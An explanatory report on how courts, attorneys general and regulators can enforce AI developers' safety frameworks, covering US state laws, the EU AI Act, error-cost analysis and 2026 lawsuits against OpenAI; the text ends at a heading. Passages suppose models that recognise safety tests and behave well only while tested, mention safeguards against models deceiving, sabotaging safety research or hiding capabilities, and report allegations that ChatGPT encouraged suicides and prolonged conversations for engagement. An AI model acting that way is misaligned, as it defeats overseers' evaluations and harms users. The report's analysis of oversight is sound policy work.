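# Error and capture when outsiders enforce AI developers' safety promises

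## Who outside an AI company can enforce its safety promises?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which dangers it tests its models for and how it will respond if it finds them. These are rare and severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. For each danger, a typical framework sets a threshold, describes the tests that show whether a model has crossed it, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases the model or uses it widely in-house. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing these frameworks in 2023, when no law required them to.

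Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do. Anthropic promised to test for the next level each time the effective computing power behind its models grew fourfold, and to pause training if its models reached a level before it could put the matching safeguards in place. One safeguard, required at the third level, was to make a model's weights hard for criminal groups to steal. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

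A promise to pause is easy to keep while a company is level with its rivals. If a competitor then releases a much stronger model, customers start to leave, investors ask questions, and each week of the promised pause widens the gap. The managers who made the promise may still believe in it, but keeping it is now far harder than they expected, and they decide whether to keep it. OpenAI's framework provides for a situation like this. The April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

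Dropping a promise for this reason can be the right decision. If one careful company stops and careless ones carry on, the danger still arrives, and the careful company has less influence over how. But managers under commercial pressure are likely to find that argument convincing even when it is wrong. Giving an outsider the power to enforce the promise takes the decision away from them. A developer may also have less to fear from keeping its promises if it knows its competitors must keep theirs.

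Ordinary law gives outsiders little power to enforce an AI company's safety promises. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and the public gives nothing in return for a policy on a company's website. An outside enforcer, meaning a court, regulator, attorney general or private litigant with legal power to hold a developer to its promises, therefore needs a statute or some general legal duty to rely on. A private litigant also needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. In US federal courts, the plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone who merely fears that a model has become more dangerous will struggle to show such an injury. State courts follow their own rules, some of which are looser.

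### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states legally require developers to comply with the framework. The first was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute,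 in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these definitions almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July and became the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three laws differ mainly in timing, penalties and what the state gets to see.

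| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 (final version) | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Who sues for penalties over a broken framework | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
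| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Agency that receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, with the attorney general |

In December 2026, then, California is the only state of the three whose attorney general can already sue a company for breaking its framework.

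In each state, the attorney general enforces what the company itself has promised. The statutes list ten topics that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of model weights and the risks of models that the company runs only internally, but they set no level of safety that a company must reach on any of them. A developer breaks the law if it carries on after a test result at which it promised to pause, but not if it promised only to take the result into account. Precise promises therefore expose a company to more legal risk than vague ones. New York's law discourages vagueness slightly, because it requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California's requires them only to describe how it "approaches" each one.

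Legislators in both states had considered setting the standard themselves. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The final text has no such ban. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before training began and to undergo annual audits. SB 53 dropped both requirements.

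Supporters of the lighter approach base their case on how little anyone yet knows. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes a dilemma for states, which may lock in bad policy if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. The report argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices while government bodies check the companies' claims.

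In California, the checking is the weaker half of that bargain. The state learns what a company is doing from four main sources: the reports that accompany each new model, a confidential summary of risks from internal use (every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule), reports of critical safety incidents, and employees who come forward. SB 53 does not require an audit, and it defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts under the heading for unauthorized access only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company could break a security promise, have its weights stolen, and have nothing to report under that heading until someone got hurt. Illinois will know more from 2028, when each large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and give that auditor access to unredacted documents.

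The penalties are also small relative to company revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for these laws to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. None of the three statutes defines how to count violations, so a prosecutor might argue that a breach repeated across several models counts several times. Their penalty sections authorize only fines, so an attorney general who wants an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) has to rely on older, more general laws.

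None of the three statutes gives private groups a right to sue a company for breaking its safety framework. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. California's SB 53 lets employees who work on these risks sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. Members of the public can submit incident reports, but the agency doesn't have to review them. All three statutes leave other legal remedies intact, so the older channels described below remain available.

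Federal law could still displace this arrangement. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). One proposal would broadly override state AI laws, and Bullock criticizes it for this in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, the law sets the standard, and a company's framework is a way of meeting it. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission and its AI Office can also designate smaller models case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. The developer of such a model must evaluate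 it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Those duties are broad, and a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 details how companies can meet them. A company that signs the Code agrees to write a safety and security framework, put it into effect and report on it to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

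The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and it may appoint independent experts to do the evaluations. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in any of the three American states. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

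A company's own promises can become legally binding in Europe too, but in narrower circumstances. If the AI Office opens talks with a developer about a systemic risk and the developer offers to take certain steps, the Commission can make that offer binding. Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of scientists can send the Office formal warnings, but the Act gives advocacy groups no right to sue the developer over these duties.

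George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws together move American regulation toward something comparable to the AI Act. That is true of the paperwork, since both systems now include a published framework, incident reports and some outside scrutiny. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, also finds an emerging consensus on the broad outline, with disagreement over definitions and scope. The two systems still differ greatly on enforcement. A regulator in Brussels can conclude that a company did too little even if it kept every promise in its framework, while the American statutes don't let an attorney general make an equivalent judgment.

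### Deceptive claims and negligence

Consumer-protection law is older than any AI statute and covers companies that those statutes leave out. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their choices. A developer that advertises a test it never ran meets that definition. The ban applies to a company's own words, but only as statements of fact. It works well when a company secretly breaks a promise, but poorly when the company announces in advance that it will stop running a test, because it has not deceived anyone about what it will do next. The three state AI laws contain a similar ban on materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. They exempt statements that the company made in good faith and that were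 reasonable at the time.

Only the Commission can sue under Section 5. State consumer laws also allow private suits, and California's Unfair Competition Law probably gives private groups their best chance. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that staff time an organization diverts to counter a harmful practice can count as such a loss, as long as the time serves its existing mission and isn't spent preparing the lawsuit. An AI safety group could try to qualify this way. The law covers "unlawful" as well as deceptive practices, and it lets courts issue injunctions, which SB 53 does not itself provide when a developer violates its own safety framework. It is uncertain whether a private group could sue over such a violation as an unlawful practice, because SB 53 preserves existing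 remedies in one clause but reserves its own penalty to the attorney general in another.

A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care, rather than whether it kept its promise. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the plaintiff's injury. Courts set the standard of care, so a developer can fully comply with its own framework and still lose. A broken promise still helps the plaintiff, because it is evidence that the company knew of the danger and thought a certain precaution sensible. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a company that takes on a protective task can also be liable for doing it carelessly, if its carelessness raised the risk or if people relied on the company to do the task.

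The California and New York legislatures seem to have had negligence claims in mind. Both statutes open with a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's adds that a developer may argue that some other person or factor caused the harm, which will often be its best defense when a criminal has misused a model. Any injured person can bring a negligence claim, but a group usually cannot unless it suffered the injury itself. With rare exceptions, courts hear these claims only after the harm has happened, and the harms that frameworks address could be far larger than any company could pay for.

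### Three ways an enforcer can fail

Each of these channels lets someone outside the company decide a technical question, and that person can get it wrong. An attorney general's staff may not understand what a test measures, or a judge may misread how a safeguard works. This lack of competence can lead to wrongful enforcement (a false positive), which punishes conduct that broke no promise or blocks a change that would have been beneficial. It can also lead to a missed breach (a false negative), in which a harmful departure from a promise is neither stopped nor punished. Missed breaches tend to attract less notice, because a company that escapes enforcement has no reason to complain.

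Capture occurs when a group steadily shifts an enforcer's decisions away from the public interest and toward the group's own. The group may be the developers under supervision, their competitors, or a political movement. An enforcer can understand the technology well and still be captured. New York and Illinois charge their regulators' running costs to the companies those regulators oversee, which spares taxpayers but also gives the companies a reason to take an interest in the regulators' budgets.

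Even an able and honest enforcer can block beneficial changes. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to run a particular test before every release, and its researchers later find that models can recognize the test and behave well only while it lasts. The researchers want to replace it with a better test, but an enforcer that reads the promise correctly and holds the company to it keeps the worse one in place.

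## When does a fallible enforcer do more harm than good?

An enforcer that makes mistakes can still be worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the good changes it blocks and the cost of running it. Lawyers and economists call this comparison error-cost analysis. Richard Posner helped bring it into legal scholarship in the 1970s, and it later became a common tool in antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing (Baker, *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, 2015).

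A simple version for AI promises starts with the changes that a developer proposes to its safety framework. Let g be the share of those changes that are beneficial, so that 1 − g is the share that are harmful. The enforcer blocks harmful changes with probability s and beneficial ones with probability f. Blocking can mean winning an injunction, or threatening penalties until the company backs down. Each harmful change blocked averts an amount of harm H, each beneficial one blocked loses a benefit B, and the process costs c per proposal. Compared with having no enforcer at all, the enforcer's average value per proposed change is:

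(1 − g)sH − gfB − c

The rate of wrongful enforcement is f, and the rate of missed breaches is 1 − s. Missed breaches have no separate term because the changes involved would also have gone ahead without an enforcer. H and B are averages, so a small chance of an enormous loss can make either large.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose that 70 percent of proposed changes are beneficial and the rest are harmful, and that the process costs 0.5 units per proposal. A harmful change does 10 units of harm, and a beneficial one brings 3 units of benefit. A competent enforcer blocks 60 percent of the harmful changes and 30 percent of the beneficial ones. Per proposal, it averts 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8 units of harm and loses 0.7 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.63 units of benefit, for a net benefit of 0.67 units after the cost of the process. An enforcer that decides by flipping a coin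 blocks half of each kind and produces a slight net loss. One captured by the developer blocks only 10 percent of harmful changes and 5 percent of beneficial ones, so the public pays for a process that has little effect.

| Enforcer | H = 10, B = 3 | H = 100, B = 3 | H = 100, B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent (s = 0.6, f = 0.3) | +0.67 | +16.87 | −3.50 |
| Coin-flipper (s = 0.5, f = 0.5) | −0.05 | +13.45 | −20.50 |
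| Captured by the developer (s = 0.1, f = 0.05) | −0.31 | +2.40 | −1.00 |

In the middle column, harmful changes make a catastrophe more likely, while beneficial ones are still worth only 3 units. Even the coin-flipper is now much better than no enforcer, but only because the average proposal does far more harm than good with these numbers, so blocking changes at random helps. An enforcer that blocked every change would do better still, at +27.4.

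In the last column, the beneficial changes also protect against catastrophe, and all three enforcers do net harm. The competent enforcer does worse than the captured one because it intervenes more often. It would have to cut its rate of wrongful blocking from 30 to 25 percent to break even.

The answer therefore depends heavily on what kind of beneficial change the enforcer blocks by mistake. If it stops a company from releasing a model a month early, the company loses revenue and its customers wait, which is a small loss compared with even a slight increase in the risk of catastrophe. But a real danger remains if the enforcer keeps a company from replacing a safety test that models have learned to recognize.

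Some beneficial changes will be protective and others only profitable. Suppose that a harmful change still does harm of 100, while a protective change brings a benefit of 100 and a profitable one a benefit of 3. The coin-flipper does more harm than good once about 40 percent of the beneficial changes are protective. For the competent enforcer, the threshold is about 83 percent. The true share is unknown, and a developer that wants to escape a promise has a strong incentive to describe the change as protective.

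### Which mistakes last longer?

The formula treats each mistake as a single loss, but some mistakes last for years. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, based an influential argument on this in his 1984 article *The Limits of Antitrust*. He argued that if a court wrongly lets a company monopolize a market, the high prices attract competitors, who eventually bring prices down. But a ruling that wrongly forbids a useful business practice binds other firms too, and "the benefits may be lost for good". He concluded that courts should lean toward leaving companies alone.

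According to *The Easterbrook Theorem* (Wright and Mungan, 2021), the Supreme Court has firmly embedded this idea in antitrust law. If Easterbrook is right, it makes sense to require stronger proof than the usual civil standard, under which a plaintiff wins by showing that a violation is more likely than not.

Manne and Wright (2010), in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, extend the argument to new products and practices. They write that economists have tended to explain unfamiliar business practices as attempts at monopoly, that courts have reacted with similar hostility, and that a more favorable understanding almost always came later. They argue that wrongful enforcement is both more likely and more harmful when the conduct is new. The warning applies to AI developers too, since their safety methods are new and change often.

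Baker compares how long the two kinds of mistake have lasted in antitrust. One study he cites covered 81 international cartels (groups of firms that conspire to fix prices or divide markets) convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, even though antitrust enforcement ended 80 percent of them. Dominant firms such as General Motors, IBM and Kodak kept their positions for decades. The Supreme Court, meanwhile, abandoned two widely criticized antitrust rulings after seven and ten years.

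Baker examines too few rulings to show how long bad precedents usually last. A 1911 ruling that barred manufacturers from fixing retail prices survived until 2007, although the Court began to narrow it after seven years and scholars still dispute whether it was a mistake. But Baker's evidence undermines the general claim that bad rulings outlast monopolies. Hovenkamp (2022) is harsher, arguing in *Antitrust Error Costs* that the economics behind Easterbrook's position was already in decline by the 1980s, and that the bias against enforcement survives mainly because firms that profit from it work to keep it.

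The antitrust argument is much weaker when the mistake is to let a company drop a safeguard. High prices attract competitors who undercut them, but no similar market pressure restores a missing safeguard. Competition may even spread the problem. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that irresponsible practices at one company could weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful. Some harms also can't be reversed, such as deaths in an attack or the theft and copying of a model's weights by criminals.

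Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept some loss now to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor buys an option. Blocking a doubtful change can work the same way, because the enforcer can still permit the change next year but can't undo a catastrophe.

This reasoning holds only if waiting is safe. If the blocked change would have closed a security hole, a theft during the delay couldn't be undone either. Easterbrook's worry about slow correction also matters more here, because AI companies replace their models within months. A mistaken ruling that lasted seven years would affect many generations of models.

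### A model in which only promise-breakers face punishment

One way to reduce wrongful enforcement is to punish only companies that broke a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this idea with a game-theoretic model of an AI race.

In the model, two developers compete for a large prize. A developer that takes safety precautions pays for them and moves more slowly than one that skips them, but skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most, and the model tracks which become common in a population of 100.

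The best outcome depends on the probability of disaster and on v, the speed of a developer that skips precautions relative to one that takes them. Below a probability of 1 − 1/v, developers do better as a group by skipping precautions. Above 1 − 1/(3v), they take precautions without any enforcement. Between these thresholds, the group would gain from taking precautions, but each developer is tempted to skip them. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this dilemma covers probabilities from about 33 to 78 percent.

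Punishing every developer that skips precautions can help in the dilemma zone, but strong punishment also suppresses risk-taking below it, where the model treats risk-taking as beneficial. To avoid that mistake, a regulator would have to know the probability of disaster in advance. Han and colleagues instead let developers agree to take precautions before they start. If a developer agrees and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows it down. A developer that refuses to agree faces no sanction.

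With this option available, the desirable behavior became dominant at low and high risk, and unsafe behavior fell in the dilemma zone. At low risk, open risk-takers who refused to promise did best. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that made promises, kept them and punished cheats did best. They were careful only with partners that had also promised, so a rival could not gain an advantage by refusing to promise. Sanctions still had to be effective, because some false promisers survived when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

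The model supports enforcing voluntary promises only under the generous assumptions that the enforcer always detects a broken promise and never punishes a developer that kept one. It therefore cannot show how many mistakes an enforcer could make before doing more harm than good, which is what the error-cost formula is meant to determine.

In the model, a disaster also harms only the developer that took the risk, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, taking the risk would be beneficial only when the chance of disaster was below about 3 percent, instead of about 33 percent. A developer that refused to promise anything could then do great damage without facing any sanction.

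Promises in the model are also mutual, and their content is fixed. A real safety framework usually binds a company whether or not its rivals make similar commitments, although the OpenAI clause described earlier leaves some room to respond to rivals. Real developers also write their own promises, so they can respond to enforcement by changing what they promise.

### Deterrence and weaker promises

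The error-cost formula treats proposals as fixed, but enforcement affects what a developer proposes. In the first illustration, 30 of every 100 proposals are harmful. If fear of the competent enforcer led the developer to drop 10 of those 30 before proposing them, the enforcer's value would rise from 0.67 to 1.12 per original proposal. If the developer also dropped 10 of its 70 beneficial proposals, the value would fall to 0.96.

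An enforcer that cannot tell good changes from bad ones provides little of this benefit. The developer has a reason to prefer beneficial changes under the competent enforcer, which blocks harmful ones 30 percentage points more often, but not under the coin-flipper, which blocks both equally often. Baker similarly notes that in antitrust, more frequent or costly wrongful enforcement can sometimes reduce deterrence. Companies that expect trouble even when they obey the law gain less from taking care to obey it.

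Deterrence also does some harm that court records don't show. Baker gives the example of a draconian penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Nobody would park there, so no court would convict an innocent driver, but a doctor rushing to save a life would not park there either. Similarly, an attorney general might never bring a mistaken case against an AI company because the company had already abandoned every improvement that might provoke one.

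Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of liability deters a company only to the extent that the company sees its own work as risky. The developers most eager to release models may be those that have wrongly convinced themselves their models are safe, and they will worry least about being sued.

A company that fears enforcement can protect itself by promising less. It might replace a clear promise to pause with a vaguer one, or move a specific test from its published framework into an internal document. The enforcer then finds fewer breaches because there is less to breach, and the public may mistake this for better behavior. The change can do harm even if the company's conduct stays the same at first, because a manager who later wants to drop the test won't have to explain the decision to anyone outside the company.

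Enforcement can affect what a company knows as well as what it says. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may avoid investigating or documenting risks because the records could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They suggest that legislatures could require such investigations or treat them as evidence that the company took care. A third remedy is strict liability for certain risks, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Ignorance would then be no defense, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that strict liability is more likely than negligence to discourage useful innovation.

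### What happened to privacy promises

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) enforcement of companies' voluntary privacy promises, which began in the late 1990s, is a useful precedent. At that time, few laws limited what most American websites could do with personal data. Companies published privacy policies largely by choice, and the FTC treated breaking one as a deceptive practice. Solove and Hartzog explain in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the agency appeared to have nothing to enforce if a company had no policy and no special statute applied.

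A company could therefore have avoided this risk by staying silent, but most made promises even after enforcement began. In 1998, the year the FTC announced its first internet privacy settlement, only 2 percent of websites had a privacy notice. By 2001, nearly all of the most popular commercial sites had one. Those figures cover different sets of sites, but an FTC survey in 2000 found at least one privacy disclosure on 88 percent of a random sample.

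The notices also spread for several other reasons. Companies hoped that voluntary policies would persuade Congress not to pass stricter laws. Seals from organizations such as TRUSTe reassured customers, and websites needed a policy to qualify for one. From 1999, federal law required financial institutions to give their customers privacy policies, and California later required commercial websites that collected personal data to have them.

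Companies also had fairly little to fear from the FTC, which filed just over 170 privacy complaints between 1997 and early 2014, about ten a year, and had limited power to impose fines. Nearly all the cases settled. The privacy record shows that promises can survive light enforcement when the alternative may be stricter regulation, but it is weaker evidence about how companies would respond to large penalties.

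The number of policies also doesn't measure their quality. Vague wording had legal advantages for companies. After September 11, 2001, several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government, and passengers sued them for breaking their privacy policies. The suits failed, mainly because the passengers couldn't show damages, and one court added that broad statements of company policy do not generally create a contract. Meanwhile, in a 2005 survey that Solove and Hartzog cite, 75 percent of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies.

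The FTC gradually responded by looking beyond the policies. It brought deception cases over a phone maker's user manual, a social network's "Add Friends" screen and Facebook's privacy settings, and it considered statements on Facebook's official blog. Solove and Hartzog describe this as a shift from broken promises to broken expectations. A company gains less from a vague policy if the enforcer can also hold it to the impression it created elsewhere. An AI developer with a cautious framework and bold safety claims in its advertising could be treated the same way. But this approach gives the enforcer more discretion, and it is easier to misjudge what people expected than what a document says.

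The FTC's two main legal tests also differ in whether they weigh the benefits of a company's conduct. A practice counts as unfair only if its injury to consumers outweighs its benefits to them or to competition, but the deception test has no such step. Johnson (2016), in *A Law and Economics Approach to Privacy Policy Misstatements*, considers whether the FTC should weigh costs and benefits in deception cases too. Without that step, an enforcer can prove that an AI company broke a promise without asking whether breaking it made the company's models safer.

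## What have outside enforcers done about AI safety promises so far?

Nearly all public enforcement of AI safety promises so far has targeted OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Two attorneys general negotiated terms with it in 2025, a watchdog group accused it in February 2026 of breaking its safety framework, and at least ten states have sued it since June. Four nonprofits have also sued OpenAI and four other developers. The lawsuits are at an early stage, so the claims in them about OpenAI's conduct are allegations unless the company has admitted them.

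Most of the suits combine two kinds of claim. Some claims would hold a company to its own words, and a court can get these wrong by mistaking what the company said or did. Others would have a judge decide how much risk a developer may take, whatever it has promised. Because the court then chooses the standard itself, it can get all of those facts right and still order something harmful.

| Case | Company's words at issue | Policy the enforcer wants | Status |
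|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring terms, October 2025 | OpenAI's charitable mission | Nonprofit control over safety decisions | In force |
| Midas Project accusation, February 2026 | Safeguards in OpenAI's framework | None | No public action by California |
| Florida, June 2026 | Claims that ChatGPT is safe and reliable | No new models without outside approval of safeguards | In state court |
| Eight states, October 14, 2026 | Safety claims and a pledge of computing power | In some demands, limits on self-improving models | In eight state courts |
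| Four nonprofits, November 12, 2026 | Executives' warnings, used as evidence of danger | No new models from five developers | Responses due mid-December at the earliest |
| California, November 16, 2026 | Claims about monitoring and secure testing | An end to an alleged public nuisance | Response due mid-December at the earliest |

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and American states supervise what nonprofits do with their assets. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could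 have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring that October on terms the two offices had negotiated.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' gains. The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a board member. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival developer, fought OpenAI's move toward profit in a separate lawsuit.

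These terms specify who makes safety decisions but leave those decisions to OpenAI. The attorneys general therefore don't have to judge models, but they could still misuse the power they kept. For example, it would be wrongful enforcement if they threatened to reopen the deal unless the committee blocked the release of a safe model.

A missed breach seems more likely. When the deal closed, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the terms only required the foundation to have at least two directors who did not within a year. If the directors approved a risky release for the sake of revenue, the attorneys general would struggle to find out, because boards rarely publish their reasons. The power to stop a release also doesn't address dangers that arise while the company is still testing a model.

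### The first accusation under SB 53

OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the framework requires at that level, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

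OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the Midas Project had misread it. The company says a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

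Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The claim is only that OpenAI broke a promise in its own safety framework. OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by changing the framework, which SB 53 allows if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not failures to comply, so it would not necessarily protect OpenAI even if the company had honestly misread its framework.

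The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nothing public shows that it acted on the accusation.

A fine would have been wrongful if OpenAI's reading is correct. But if the Midas Project is right and the missing safeguards mattered, California missed a breach, and other developers may conclude that they can narrow a promise in the same document that announces a release.

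### Florida's lawsuit

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. The ten counts cover deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits, and court orders to end the practices.

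The promises at issue come mostly from OpenAI's marketing. The Florida Attorney General's complaint quotes the company's statement that safety is core to its mission, and cites posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. Other advertisements present ChatGPT as a reliable aid for running a farm or managing one's health care. Florida alleges that the product encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and collected children's data without parental oversight.

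A court can check some of these claims more easily than others. It can test whether a parental control works as OpenAI describes, but courts usually treat a slogan about a company's mission as puffery, meaning vague praise that no reasonable customer relies on. Florida also complains that the advertisements don't mention ChatGPT's mistakes, and OpenAI can answer that the product has long displayed a warning about them.

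On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI until the court decides the case. The state wants to stop the company from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. The order would also bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

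The request to halt development relies on the law of public nuisance, which lets a state act against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health or safety. Courts developed it for problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads, and they have disagreed about applying it to products. A California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

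Florida says OpenAI has already endorsed the halt. It cites an essay by OpenAI and a public letter signed by 1,300 people in the industry, according to Slashdot. Both documents support compulsory slowdowns if necessary. Florida argues that the defendants have asked the government "to tie them to the mast." But supporting a slowdown for every developer is not a promise to stop alone. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

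OpenAI had recently announced its own pause, saying it would resume training its most capable models only once it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements" in place. That is much closer to a promise that an outsider could enforce, although OpenAI would still decide which improvements were enough.

The defendants moved Florida's case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida had relied only on state law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The case was still pending in state court in mid-October.

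The temporary injunction carries a particular risk of wrongful enforcement because the judge would have to rule before a trial tested the evidence. Florida cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior. Walker and Lotz note that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. A judge who treated every incident as a near-disaster would overestimate the danger.

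A judge could also reject the whole motion because a halt seems too drastic, which would leave false assurances to parents in place for years while the case continues. To avoid both mistakes, the court could order OpenAI to correct any false safety claims, and could decide separately whether to restrict its research.

### The suits by eight states

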